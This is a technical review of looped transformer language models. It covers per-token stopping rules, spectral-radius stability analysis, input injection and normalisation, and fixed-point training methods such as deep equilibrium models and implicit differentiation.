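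Huang and colleagues keep looping tokens that have converged, but store only the last loop's keys and values instead of every loop's. With five loops, this cuts the number of stored sets from 12 to 4 and raises perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by at most 0.85%. They note that their measurements don't establish how well a stopping rule based on the residual would work.

Logan found a similar spread by measuring the model's output instead of its state. The model uses about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 135 million parameters, and it ran eight loops on average in training. Its output settles quickly on average, but at different loops for different tokens. If a token counts as moving while the KL divergence between its successive outputs exceeds 0.001, 96% of tokens were moving at loop 4, 73% at loop 6, 33% at loop 7, 10% at loop 8 and 0.1% at loop 16. Logan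 puts the median token's convergence at about loop 6, which fits these figures if a token whose output barely changes on loop 7 is counted as having converged at loop 6.

### Stopping on the output

Logan's stopping rule applies the same measurement while the model runs:

1. Run one more loop and decode the state into output probabilities.
2. Compute the KL divergence from the previous loop's probabilities.
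3. If it is below a threshold, freeze the token and keep its output. Otherwise, return to step 1.

With this rule, the model matched the loss of running eight loops on every token while averaging 4.94 loops, or 38% fewer. Much of that reduction is possible without the rule. Running five loops on every token gave a loss of 3.199, compared with 3.192 for the rule at the same average and 3.189 for the eight-loop standard. The rule helped more at an average of three loops, where its loss was 3.231, compared with 3.272 for running three loops on every token.

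Logan also trained a linear classifier, the router, to decide when to stop by predicting from a token's current state whether its most probable output would still change after a given loop. The training labels came from long runs of the same model. The router needed an average of 7.99 loops to match the quality of eight, so it saved almost no computation. At an average of five loops, its loss was 3.268, which was worse than giving every token five loops. Logan's explanation is that the router has to infer from one state what the KL rule measures directly from two successive outputs.

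Another learned rule, the halting head, fails differently. It is a small extra layer that gives, after each loop, the probability that the token should stop there. Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, trained such heads into models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and a limit of eight loops. The heads predicted an average of 3.6 to 3.8 loops, but tokens actually ran for 7.6 to 7.9. The standard rule stops a token once its accumulated stopping probability reaches 90%. A token with an 18% chance of stopping at loop 8 has accumulated at most 82% by loop 7, so it runs all eight loops even if its predicted average is 3.7. Wu and colleagues trace this to a training loss that scores a blend of the states from all loops and never the single state at which a token stops. Scoring every loop separately reduced the actual number of loops to about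 three, but only with a strong penalty on late stops.

Training a gate jointly with the model also changes the trajectory the gate uses to decide when to stop. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) separated the effect of joint training from the gate's ability to choose a stopping point, using small models that evaluate arithmetic expressions modulo 23. A model without a learned gate, stopped when its top answer led the runner-up by a wide enough margin, reached 99% accuracy with about 1.5 loops on average. No model with a jointly trained gate reached 99%. Gates fitted afterwards to the frozen gate-free model stopped well, so the gates were expressive enough and joint training was the more likely cause of the lower accuracy. Results were closer on the released Ouro models, where simple rules beat the built-in gate on accuracy in five of twelve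 comparisons.

### Small, turning steps

Decoding a distribution over the whole vocabulary after every loop takes a lot of computation, so some stopping rules use only the hidden state. Pappone and colleagues based their rule on what they call a two-scale picture. Their model loops layer 4 by itself, then layers 5 and 6 together, then layer 7. Within each looped section, the state takes small, turning steps, which they describe as local refinement. Moving from one section to the next changes the state much more, and they describe this movement through the sections as a slower drift. Over training, successive steps became "increasingly orthogonal", although angles of 50 to 60 degrees are still well short of a right angle. The evidence comes from a single small model. The larger jumps between sections are also not surprising, because different sections have different weights.

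Because a threshold on step length can misjudge a turning state, Pappone and colleagues measure the change between successive steps instead, which they call acceleration:

dᵢ = sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ = ‖dᵢ − dᵢ₋₁‖

Their rule stops the loop when a is below a threshold twice in a row. Here is an invented sequence of two-component states, starting from (0, 0), with a threshold of 0.5 for both rules:

| Loop | State | Step length | Acceleration |
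|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0) | 4 | – |
| 2 | (4, 2) | 2 | 4.47 |
| 3 | (3.6, 2) | 0.4 | 2.04 |
| 4 | (3.6, 1) | 1 | 1.08 |
| 5 | (3.9, 1) | 0.3 | 1.04 |
| 6 | (3.9, 1.2) | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 7 | (3.8, 1.2) | 0.1 | 0.22 |

A rule that requires only one short step stops at loop 3, just before the state moves by a full unit. The acceleration rule stops at loop 7. In hindsight, the steps stay below 0.5 from loop 5 onwards, so the first rule stops two loops early and the second two loops late. If the step-length rule required two short steps in a row, it would stop at loop 6.

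In the experiments of Pappone and colleagues, raising the threshold from 0.00001 to 0.01 under the acceleration rule cut the time per token from about 580 to 360 milliseconds and left perplexity essentially unchanged. The KL rule also preserved quality but ran more slowly, and the step-length rule lost quality above 0.001. However, the same threshold can be stricter for acceleration than for step length. Acceleration is the difference between successive steps. For two steps of length ℓ at an angle θ, its size is 2ℓ sin(θ/2), which equals ℓ at 60 degrees. If the second step is half as long as the first, acceleration at that angle is about 1.7 times the second step. At the angles in this model, acceleration is therefore about as large as the step, or somewhat larger, and it does not vanish while the state circles. Part of the acceleration rule's advantage may come from this added strictness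 and from requiring the threshold to be met twice.

The acceleration rule can also stop while a state is still moving. If a state moves one unit to the right on every loop, all its steps are identical and its acceleration is zero, so the rule stops at loop 3. The step-length rule correctly never stops. Sliders, the steadily drifting tokens in Huginn, are the closest real example.

### What stopping token by token saves

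The natural competitor of any such rule is a smaller fixed number of loops for every token. Li, Lu and Ni (2026), in *FlyingStart*, work out when a per-token rule can win. If a token starts at distance d₀ from its fixed point and each loop multiplies the distance by ρ, the number of loops needed to come within δ is

k = log(d₀/δ) / log(1/ρ), rounded up

If d₀ and ρ are the same for all tokens, every token gets within δ of its fixed point on the same loop, so the per-token rule is equivalent to a fixed depth. Huginn is fairly close to this case because its random starting states are about equally far from the fixed points, and each loop multiplies the distance by about 0.745.

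On 5,078 mathematics word problems, Huginn scored 61.5% with all 32 loops, or 132 layers per token. Stopping each token once its relative change fell below 10% gave 60.4% with 44.3 layers per token, while running ten loops for every token gave 59.9% with 44. Running fewer loops accounts for nearly all of the reduction in computation, and choosing the number of loops for each token adds about half a percentage point of accuracy.

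Li and colleagues therefore change the starting point. Copying the previous token's final state barely helps, because neighbouring tokens have different fixed points. The distance from the copied state to the new fixed point is 1.09 times the fixed point's length, compared with 1.17 when starting from noise. A linear map fitted to the previous token's final state and the current input reduces this error to between 0.65 and 0.73. The formula predicts a saving of 1.8 loops per token, and they measured 1.7.

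The average number of loops per token can also overstate the time saved, because sequences are processed in batches and each batch has to wait for its slowest token. In one of Wu and colleagues' models, tokens stopped after 2.8 loops on average, but a batch of 32 sequences ran for 4.4. At 4.4 loops, the model had almost no advantage over one without a halting head.

*Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) reduces the waiting by rebuilding the batch between loops, so that new tokens can replace finished ones. A token that stops at loop 3 also has no loop-4 keys and values for later tokens to attend to, so the system either copies its last ones forward or keeps a single set shared across loops. Throughput rose by a factor of 1.32 to 1.53 for Ouro and 1.30 to 1.37 for Huginn. These gains are relative to running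 every token to full depth (4 and 16 loops, respectively), which is an easier baseline to beat than running every token for a smaller, well-chosen number of loops.

### Difficulty or token type

A token's convergence depth may be only a rough guide to how hard the token is for the model. Under the KL rule, Logan found that whitespace stopped after 3.58 loops on average, numerals after 3.81, punctuation after 4.16 and words after 4.25. These averages give some support for linking depth to difficulty, but they span only two thirds of a loop, and in a smaller model trained on simple children's stories, numerals took longest. Logan attributes the reversal to the data, since the stories contain easy, recurring arithmetic, while numerals in educational web text are often isolated facts that more loops can't resolve. The two models also differ in size and in training loops, so this explanation is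 untested. If it is right, a token can settle early either because it is easy or because more loops wouldn't improve the prediction.

A token's type and its difficulty are hard to separate in ordinary text. *LoopCD* (2026) lists the hardest token types in Huginn's answers to 600 grade-school mathematics problems. Numbers, arithmetic operators, punctuation and markers of reasoning steps are prominent in the list, and these are also the tokens where the calculation happens.

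The arithmetic task of Popescu and colleagues is a cleaner test because the type of answer stays the same, a number from 0 to 22, while the expression can contain up to ten operations. For expressions with more operations, the model's predictions stayed uncertain for more loops and its hidden states settled more slowly. The pattern held for expressions harder than any in training. This is good evidence that convergence depth can track difficulty, at least in a small model trained on one synthetic task.

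The number of loops a token takes to settle depends on the starting state as well as the token. Moving Huginn's starting state closer to the fixed point removes 1.7 loops without making any token easier. The settling point also doesn't show when the model reached its answer, right or wrong. On the arithmetic task, a rule based on the model's confidence stopped after 1.26 loops on average with 100% accuracy, while a rule based on the movement of the hidden state used 5.80 of the 6 loops.

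*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) measures this gap in larger models by finding the first loop after which the most probable token never changes. In Ouro, Parcae and a recurrent version of OLMo, 73% to 88% of the change in the output distribution came after that loop. Tokens settled more gradually in Huginn. A third settled at loop 1, but it took 8 to 11 of the 16 loops for 90% to settle.

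## Why some loops settle and others drift

Over 128 loops, Huginn, Parcae and the retrofitted Llama settle while Ouro drifts, even though all four repeat a fixed block of layers. Whether a loop settles depends on what one pass through the block does to a small error in the state, and especially on how much of the old state each pass carries forward. Input injection and normalisation both change that amount. The evidence for the role of injection, or more exactly of the matrix that usually comes with it, is fairly strong. Papers from April and October 2026 give conflicting evidence on normalisation.

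### One loop's effect on a small error

Let z* be a fixed point of the update map f, and start the loop at z* + δ, where δ is a small error. To a first approximation,

f(z* + δ) ≈ f(z*) + Jδ = z* + Jδ

where J is the Jacobian at z*. One loop turns the error δ into Jδ, and t loops turn it into Jᵗδ. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the error's length changes by a factor of |λ|ᵗ, so the direction with the largest |λ| eventually dominates. That is why small errors die out when the spectral radius ρ is below 1, and why some grow when it is above 1. At exactly 1, this approximation can't settle the matter. The maps x → x − x³ and x → x + x³ both have a slope of 1 at zero, but zero attracts under the first map and repels under the second.

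The same calculation also shows how fast a loop settles. A loop needs about ln 1000 / (−ln ρ) passes to shrink an error a thousandfold, where ρ is the spectral radius. That is 5 passes at a spectral radius of 0.25, 10 at 0.5, 66 at 0.9 and 687 at 0.99. A model at 0.99 would still have more than a quarter of its initial error after 128 loops, so someone running a test of that length could easily mistake it for a drifting model.

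A single slow direction is enough to delay the whole state from settling. Buehlmaier (2026), in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, built small looped models with random weights in which each of 32 channels keeps a set fraction of its previous value. With that fraction at 0.5 in every channel, the state settled after 168 loops. Raising it to 0.99 in only one channel increased this to 1,535 loops.

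All of this holds only near the fixed point. A low spectral radius doesn't show how large the basin of attraction is, or whether the model's starting state lies inside it.

### Jacobians too large to write out

For a text of 100 tokens, Huginn's whole state has 528,000 numbers, and the Jacobian has about 279 billion entries. Researchers avoid writing it out by computing only its product with a chosen vector v, called a Jacobian-vector product. One way is to nudge the state both ways along v and compare the results:

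Jv ≈ [f(z + εv) − f(z − εv)] / 2ε

This takes two runs of the loop. Automatic differentiation, the technique that computes gradients in training, gives the product without the approximation.

Power iteration then finds the spectral radius:

1. Pick a random vector v of length 1.
2. Compute Jv and record its length.
3. Rescale the result to length 1, call it v, and return to step 2.

Each round multiplies v's component along every eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so the component with the largest eigenvalue comes to dominate and the recorded length approaches ρ. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), the error after K rounds shrinks like (λ₂/λ₁)ᴷ, where λ₁ and λ₂ are the sizes of the largest and second-largest eigenvalues. After 50 rounds, this factor is about 0.005 if λ₂ is 90% of λ₁, and about 0.61 if λ₂ is 99%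 of λ₁.

That formula assumes a single largest eigenvalue, which looped models may not have. When a state spirals around a fixed point, J has a pair of complex eigenvalues of equal size, so v keeps rotating and its recorded length may never settle. Buehlmaier instead used the average growth per round over many rounds, ‖Jᵏv‖^(1/k). On models small enough to calculate the value directly from the full matrix, this estimate differed from the direct result by at most 0.008.

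Papers also report singular values. The largest singular value is the most that one loop can stretch any error, while the spectral radius is the long-run growth factor per loop. The largest singular value can be well above 1 even when the spectral radius is below 1, because an error can grow before it shrinks away. In Buehlmaier's models that kept 30% of their state per loop and settled, the largest singular value averaged 1.88 and the spectral radius 0.84. A stability test based on singular values would have wrongly classed these models as unstable.

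Buehlmaier also proves that, because no token attends to later ones, the eigenvalues of the full Jacobian are the eigenvalues of each token's own block. If a single token's block has an eigenvalue with magnitude above 1, the spectral radius for the whole text is therefore above 1 too.

*Quantizing Looped Transformers* (Li, 2026) computed Huginn's full Jacobian after 32 loops on 30 prompts and found a mean spectral radius of 1.064, with values above 1 on nine prompts. The other 21 were no higher than 1, so those nine must average more than 1.21. Yet Huginn's state settles for nearly all tokens, and *FlyingStart* found that its distance from the fixed point shrinks by a factor of about 0.745 per loop. Both results can hold if a few tokens orbit or move away while the rest converge. Wide orbits are too rare to account for nine prompts in 30, so the cause would have to be narrow orbits or states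 that had not yet reached their fixed points. Li's measurements don't distinguish between these.

### What each loop keeps

Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, split the update of a looped model into three parts:

x′ = Ax + Be + R(x, e)

Here x is the old state, x′ the new one and e the embedded input. The matrix A determines how much of the old state passes straight through, B brings in the input, and R covers attention and the feed-forward networks. The equation has this form because each transformer layer adds its result to what it receives. If the loop first mixes state and input into u = Ax + Be, and the layers then add F(u), the output is u + F(u), so R(x, e) is F(Ax + Be).

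Without input injection, the layers receive x and return x + F(x), so A is the identity matrix I and all its eigenvalues are 1. The linear part of the update copies every error unchanged into the next loop, which Prairie and colleagues call marginal stability. Whether the loop settles depends entirely on R. If the Jacobian of R has a real eigenvalue μ, the full loop multiplies errors along its eigenvector by 1 + μ, so they shrink only if μ is between −2 and 0. The loop needs errors to shrink in every direction to settle, but the architecture doesn't guarantee this.

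Repeating the same weights makes drift worse. When A is the identity, the state after N loops is the starting state plus N updates. Updates from independent random layers point in unrelated directions and partly cancel, as in a random walk, while updates from a repeated layer tend to point the same way. A hundred independent updates of length 1 move the state about 10 units, but a hundred aligned ones move it 100. *Loop-μP* (2026) measured this effect in untrained models. Shrinking each update in proportion to the square root of the depth kept the state at a moderate size in a stack of independent layers, but in a looped stack the updates had to shrink in proportion to the number of loops.

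Most models with injection join the state and the input into one long vector and multiply it by a learned matrix, so A is part of that matrix and can shrink the state. If ρ(A) is below 1, the linear part on its own settles at

x* = (I − A)⁻¹Be

which depends on the input and not on the starting state. But injection alone isn't enough. A model that simply adds e to the state has A = I and B = I, and its linear part reaches x₀ + te after t loops, which grows forever. So it is the shrinking of the old state that provides the stability, and the injected input keeps the settled state informative.

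Blayney and colleagues prove that a wide model with a standard random initialisation starts with ρ(A) below 1. If the entries of A have standard deviation σ and the state has D dimensions, ρ(A) is close to σ√D. The common Xavier initialisation gives about 0.82. In trained models, they measured 0.48 for the retrofitted Llama, 0.45 for TinyLlama and 0.52 for OLMo-2. The last two are also small models that McLeish and colleagues had converted in the same way. At those values, the linear part shrinks errors a thousandfold in 9 to 11 loops.

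For Huginn, Blayney and colleagues found a ρ(A) of 0.24, though the linear form doesn't strictly hold because Huginn normalises its state inside every layer. The observed factor is 0.745 per loop, so shrinking errors a thousandfold takes 24 loops rather than the five that 0.24 would imply. Even where the linear form holds, the full Jacobian is A plus the Jacobian of R, so ρ(A) alone doesn't determine how errors shrink or grow. Buehlmaier proves for one class of normalised models that ρ(A) below 1 keeps the state bounded and guarantees that a fixed point exists, but not that the state reaches it. One or two in every ten of the random models were still moving after 20,000 loops.

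The layer that mixes state and input is also the most delicate part of Huginn. Li rounded weights to 4 bits, a common way to save memory. Rounding the whole looped core left 87.9% of the model's top predictions unchanged, while rounding only the mixing layer left 10.5% unchanged and raised the spectral radius above 1 on all 30 prompts. Removing the accumulated error before each pass raised the share of unchanged predictions from 10.4% to 69.2%, so much of the damage came from errors feeding back into the loop. In the retrofitted Llama, the same kind of rounding left the loop stable, but accuracy on GSM8K still fell to zero. The state quickly settled at a constant distance from its original path, as if the fixed point had moved.

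### Setting the spectral radius by hand

Prairie and colleagues found that ρ(A) reached 1 or more in training runs that diverged and stayed below 1 in those that converged. This suggests that a high ρ(A) causes divergence, but instability that has already begun could also raise ρ(A).

Blayney and colleagues took the 140-million-parameter version of Parcae, replaced its learned matrix A with a single number ρ, and trained separate models with ρ at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. They trained the models with about eight loops on average and never more than 16, then ran them for up to 128 loops.

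With ρ at 1.0, the state kept growing and perplexity rose once the model ran past its training range, while both stayed steady in the stable models. Blayney and colleagues also tracked how widely each layer spreads its attention over earlier tokens. At 0.25 this pattern stayed close to the one at loop 16, but at 1.0 it drifted away. Because they changed only A, the model at 1.0 still received its input on every loop, so this is good evidence that injection without shrinkage does not stabilise a loop. The experiment tested no values between 0.75 and 1.0, so it doesn't show whether stability is lost gradually or suddenly. It measured text prediction, and steady perplexity doesn't mean that extra loops improve reasoning.

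Blayney and colleagues also tested injection and normalisation together in untrained 12-layer models. Without injection, every arrangement of normalisation was unstable. With injection, most became stable, but the one Ouro uses was still unstable. They call this curious and don't explain it. This suggests that adding injection to Ouro might not be enough to make it settle, although a trained model could behave differently from an untrained one.

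Of the four released models, Ouro is the only one that drifts and the only one without injection. Normalisation doesn't separate it from the others, since Ouro and Huginn both normalise the state before it re-enters the loop, while Parcae and the retrofitted Llama don't. Four models that differ in many other ways are weak evidence by themselves, but this pattern agrees with the controlled experiments.

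### Labovich's argument for injection and normalisation

The loop x → 0.5x settles but is useless, because it converges to 0 whatever its input. In *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, Labovich (2026) asks which architectures can have fixed points that attract nearby states and also depend on the input.

In a loop without injection, the input enters only as the starting state. The loop's fixed points solve f(x) − x = 0, which has as many equations as unknowns. Solutions of such a system are normally isolated, as two curves drawn at random on a page cross at separate points. Labovich proves that for almost all weights, under a mild technical assumption, the fixed points are isolated and countable. If normalisation confines the state to a bounded region, there are only finitely many. The input doesn't shift these fixed points and only determines which one the state settles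 into, as the sign of the starting value did for the map x → x + 0.5(x − x³).

A finite list isn't necessarily a short one, however. There are only finitely many completed sudoku grids, and a model with one attractor for each would have all the answers it needs. The harder problem is learning which starting states should lead to which attractor, and a further result concerns this. By the chain rule, the effect of the starting state on the state after T loops is a product of Jacobians:

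dx_T/dx₀ = J_T · … · J₂ · J₁

Near an attracting fixed point, this product shrinks exponentially. At a spectral radius of 0.9, only about a thousandth of the input's influence remains after 66 loops, so training gets almost no signal about how to change the input's encoding. If the spectral radius is above 1, the loop practically never reaches the fixed point. At exactly 1, convergence is very slow and the gradients for the weights can explode. Labovich concludes that loops without injection have no good regime.

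With injection, the input e acts on every pass. If the state settles at x* and the spectral radius there is below 1, the fixed point moves smoothly with the input:

dx*/de = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂f/∂e

For x → 0.5x + e, this gives 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, which matches the fixed point at 2e. The input continues to affect the state even as the influence of the starting state fades.

Where the input enters also matters. In Labovich's external version, a mixture of state and input replaces the state before the layer acts. In the internal version, the old state passes through unchanged and the input affects only the update. Suppose that mixing multiplies the state by 0.5 and the layer has slope h. Each pass then multiplies an error by 0.5(1 + h) in the external version and by 1 + 0.5h in the internal one. The external loop is stable for h between −3 and 1, and the internal loop for h between −4 and 0. A layer that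 does almost nothing has h near 0, which is well inside the external range but at the edge of the internal one. The internal version has this problem because, like a loop without injection, it carries the old state forward in full.

Outer normalisation, which rescales the state as it leaves a layer or loop, can make both versions settle. It divides the state by its size, which divides small errors by the same amount. If the layers have made the state six times larger, normalisation makes small errors six times smaller and removes any error along the state's direction.

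These arguments are about what happens after many loops, but Ouro uses only four. Loopie, a pair of models that *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes as the strongest open looped transformers, uses two. The input's influence has little time to fade over so few loops.

### Chess, sudoku and running parity

Labovich trained one-layer looped transformers on three tasks, with at most 30 loops in training, and tested them on harder problems with 500:

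- Chess: find the best move in puzzles rated 1600 to 2000, after training on puzzles below 1600.
- Sudoku: solve the hardest fifth of a large collection, after training on the rest.
- Prefix sums: for each position in a 512-bit string, decide whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, after training on 32-bit strings.

The table shows the percentage of these harder problems that models solved completely. Each figure is an average over ten training runs for the best of 12 configurations.

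| Task | No injection | Injection, no outer normalisation | Injection and outer normalisation | Ordinary 15-layer transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 17.2 | 36.8 | 41.3 | 40.5 |
| Sudoku | 8.5 | 21.3 | 34.7 | 0.2 |
| Prefix sums | 0.0 | 95.6 | 99.9 | – |

Injection makes a large difference on all three tasks. Without it, models fail completely on prefix sums, which fits the theory well. A longer string means a larger state with different fixed points, so what a model learned about choosing among the old ones doesn't carry over. Outer normalisation helps substantially on sudoku and less elsewhere. On chess, a transformer with no loop does about as well as the best looped model, so that task provides little evidence about the value of looping.

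Labovich also used power iteration to measure the spectral radius of the full Jacobian in sudoku models at their settled states. Wherever the state had converged, the radius was below 1, between 0.89 and 0.97. This is nearly true by definition, because a loop rarely converges to a point that repels it. Leaving the normalisation out of the Jacobian at the same states raised the spectral radius from 0.96 to 5.59 in one model and from 0.95 to 2,130 in another, so these models rely on normalisation for their stability. But models that Labovich trained without outer normalisation also reached values of 0.93 to 0.97, provided they used external injection. Models with internal injection and no outer normalisation did not converge on any test puzzle.

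In one of the converged models with external injection and no outer normalisation, the mixing matrix A had a spectral radius ρ(A) of 1.06, while the full loop had a spectral radius of 0.97. The nonlinear layers can therefore stabilise a loop even when ρ(A) is above 1.

Models that converged more often weren't always more accurate. The model with the best score on hard puzzles, 37.1%, converged on only two of the five puzzles that Labovich checked. Another converged on all five and scored 21.0%, and a third converged on four but solved no hard puzzles. Five puzzles per model is a tiny sample, but the pattern fits Labovich's description of stability as necessary but not sufficient, though the best solver's results cast doubt on whether it is even necessary.

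Buehlmaier found a clearer case of stability without correctness. A small model learned to copy a symbol along a sequence in eight loops. Training made its fixed point more stable, lowering the spectral radius from 0.84 to about 0.72. But the model gave the right answer only within a few loops of the eighth, and no longer gave it by the time its state had settled.

### Normalisation or agreement?

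Viakhirev and colleagues tested normalisation directly by removing it only from the state that re-enters Ouro's loop, leaving the final step before the output intact. On the two-answer Boolean circuits where the larger Ouro model normally peaks at 0.642, its accuracy without normalisation between loops was 0.500 after two loops, 0.058 after three and zero after four. Zero is far worse than guessing and means the model's top prediction was no longer either of the two possible answers.

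The state never grew to much more than twice its size after the first loop, so an exploding state does not explain the drift. The output changed far more, and after two loops the prediction was spread almost evenly over the whole vocabulary. A new linear classifier trained on the states after four loops did little better than chance, so the state had lost the information too, at least in any simple form.

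This result might suggest that looped models need normalisation between loops. To find out, Viakhirev and colleagues trained small models from scratch, with and without it, using four loops and 16 training runs for each version. These models have 19 million parameters and, like Ouro, apparently no input injection. Accuracy on the circuit task was as follows:

| Loops at test time | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
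|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With normalisation between loops | 0.492 | 0.713 | 0.963 | 0.772 | 0.618 | 0.584 |
| Without | 0.790 | 0.948 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.981 | 0.932 |

The models without normalisation did better at every depth. The difference was similar but smaller on a second task, looking up an entry in a list. Viakhirev and colleagues therefore propose that extra loops stay usable only when the loop at test time matches the one used in training. On this view, removing normalisation broke Ouro because the later parts of the model had learned to work with normalised states.

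A repair experiment supports this. Small models were trained with normalisation, which was then removed. Retraining only the output layer recovered about a third of the accuracy lost on the circuit task, and retraining the last layer of the loop as well recovered all of it. Buehlmaier's copying model shows a similar dependence on a different component, the fraction of the state that it carries over. Setting this fraction to zero after training cut accuracy from 1.00 to 0.14, although models trained with it at zero nearly always learned the task.

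Viakhirev and colleagues acknowledge that agreement can't be the whole explanation, because their normalised models ran with exactly the loop they had trained with and still got worse beyond four passes. They suggest that without normalisation the state grows, so each update becomes smaller relative to it and the loop effectively settles. They didn't measure the size of the updates, so this remains a guess.

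The conflict with Labovich is partly about definitions. Viakhirev and colleagues ask whether a model can tolerate extra loops on problems of the same difficulty, while Labovich asks whether it can use them on harder problems. On harder versions of the lookup task, none of the small models scored above 3%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Labovich's best results also combine normalisation with injection, which was not tested in the small models. Some disagreement remains over models without injection. Among these, Labovich's best sudoku score was 8.5% with outer normalisation and 3.1% without it, the opposite of what the circuit task would suggest.

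Results from the small models also count against a premise of Labovich's framework, that only a fixed point makes a model safe to run for any number of loops. In the models without normalisation, the length of the state grew almost fivefold between 1 and 32 loops, so the state had not reached a fixed point, yet accuracy at 32 loops, eight times the training depth, was still 0.932. Accuracy was already falling, however, and the test doesn't show that these models can run safely for any number of loops. For a model that will only run a few times deeper than in training, a slow drift may be good enough if the output layer still gives accurate answers.

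## Training a model to reach a fixed point

Ordinary training scores a looped model's predictions after some number of passes, so any fixed point is a by-product. Researchers have also trained models specifically to reach a fixed point. One approach defines the model's output as the fixed point and solves for it. Another keeps the loop and penalises large values in the Jacobian. Both approaches make models more stable, but running more loops than usual doesn't improve a language model's answers with either one.

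### Solving instead of looping

A looped model's output depends on how many passes it makes. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, instead defined the output as the state z* that satisfies

z* = f(z*, x)

for an input x. Looping is then only one way to find z*. Another is to look for the point where g(z) = f(z, x) − z equals zero. Newton's method does this by following the slope of g to where it would reach zero. For x → 0.99x + 1, looping needs nearly 700 passes to shrink the error a thousandfold. Newton's method reaches the fixed point at 100 in one step, because g is a straight line.

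A transformer's map isn't linear, and its Jacobian is too large to invert. Bai and colleagues therefore used Broyden's method, which builds up an estimate of the inverse from the steps it has already taken. On a standard collection of Wikipedia text, their models often did better than ordinary models with similar parameter counts, and training took up to 88% less memory.

A solver can also find a fixed point that looping would never reach. For x → 2x + 1, Newton's method finds −1, which repels nearby states. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026) avoids this by limiting how much the map can stretch the distance between any two states, which guarantees that looping leads to a single fixed point. *Consistency Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026) reduces the number of solver steps by training a network to map intermediate states directly to the solution.

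### The gradient without the history

Training needs to know how z* changes with the weights θ. Write the map as F(z, θ), with the input held constant. The weights affect F directly, and also through z*, so differentiating both sides of z* = F(z*, θ) gives

dz*/dθ = J dz*/dθ + ∂F/∂θ

where J is the Jacobian at z*. Moving the J term to the left gives

(I − J) dz*/dθ = ∂F/∂θ

and therefore

dz*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ

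The last step requires that J has no eigenvalue equal to 1. This technique is called implicit differentiation because it differentiates an equation that z* satisfies rather than the procedure that found z*.

The usual method, backpropagation through time, works backwards through every pass, so it has to store each pass's intermediate results, and memory use grows with the number of passes. The formula above contains only quantities at z*, which don't depend on the path taken to reach it. Training can therefore store intermediate results for just one pass at the end.

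The earlier passes still count. When the spectral radius of J is below 1,

(I − J)⁻¹ = I + J + J² + J³ + …

The first term covers the weights' effect on the last pass. The second covers their effect on the pass before it, which travels through one more pass, and so on. At the fixed point every pass has the same Jacobian, so one recorded pass is enough to compute every term. If g is now the gradient of the loss with respect to z*, repeating v ← g + Jᵀv from v = 0 sums the series without forming a matrix.

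Huang and colleagues used this to speed up reinforcement learning on a 1.6-billion-parameter model with six loops. They saved the final states while the model generated its answers, then ran the backward calculation over a single pass. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 40.6% to 61.7%, compared with 63.2% for full backpropagation. That 1.5-point gap is about as large as the gap between two runs that computed nearly the same gradient. Scoring the answers and computing the gradients took half as long as with full backpropagation.

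The fixed-point gradient also does not account for how quickly the state settles. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the map z → az + (1 − a)e has the fixed point e for any value of a. Starting from 0, the state after R loops is (1 − aᴿ)e. Ordinary training can bring this state closer to e by lowering a, but the fixed-point gradient with respect to a is zero. This may help explain why deep equilibrium models tend to need more solver steps as training goes on, as *Solve the Loop* reports for its own baseline.

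### Keeping only the first term

Adding up the series takes time, so many models replace (I − J)⁻¹ with I. This one-step approximation keeps only the weights' effect on the last pass. In one dimension, the true factor is 1/(1 − J):

| J | True factor | One-step approximation | First four terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.875 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 3.439 |

The one-term approximation misses half of the gradient when J = 0.5 and 90% of it when J = 0.9. With b terms, it misses a share of Jᵇ, so recovering at least 90% of the gradient takes 4 terms when J = 0.5 and 22 when J = 0.9.

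In one dimension, a larger learning rate can make up for a gradient that is too small. With more dimensions, the one-step approximation understates slow directions more than fast ones, which changes the gradient's direction. The approximate gradient can even point the wrong way. For example, the Jacobian with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has a spectral radius of 0.5. If the weights simply add to the state and the loss gradient at the fixed point is (1, −1), the one-step gradient for the weights is also (1, −1), but the true gradient is (2, 38). A small training step using the one-step gradient would therefore increase the loss.

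How much the one-step gradient hurts performance varies between models. In a 60-million-parameter language model, *Solve the Loop* found a perplexity of 34.05 with the one-step gradient and 33.91 with the full gradient, which needed 4.8 times the memory and took 2.7 times as long per step. *Solve the Loop* also cites figures for TRM, the small puzzle-solving network, in which the one-step gradient cut accuracy on hard sudokus from 87.4% to 56.5%. HRM also trains with the one-step gradient, but Ren and Liu (2026) found in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* that the fixed-point assumption behind it can fail in practice.

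Early in training there may be no stable fixed point, and Huang and colleagues found that using endpoint gradients from the start destabilised training. Truncated backpropagation avoids this problem by working backwards through the last few passes the model made. Its gradient is exact for those passes and approaches the fixed-point gradient as the state settles.

Truncation also changes what the model learns. Huang and colleagues trained models with exactly five loops and then ran them for 64. Perplexity rose by more than 25% in the models trained with full backpropagation, but by at most 2% in those trained with backpropagation through only the last two loops. One possible reason is that truncated training can't adjust the early loops to suit an output at exactly loop five.

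### Attractor Models

*Solve the Loop*, published by Jacob Fein-Ashley and Paria Rashidinejad in May 2026, applies these ideas to language models of up to 770 million parameters. An Attractor Model predicts a token as follows:

1. An ordinary stack of layers, the backbone, proposes a state y₀ that the model could already decode into a prediction.
2. A smaller module of one or two layers refines the state with the map y → T(y + y₀), so y₀ acts as an injected input.
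3. A solver looks for the fixed point of this map. It stops when the residual falls below about 0.02% to 0.03% of the state's length, or at a limit of 32 or 64 steps.
4. The model decodes the result.

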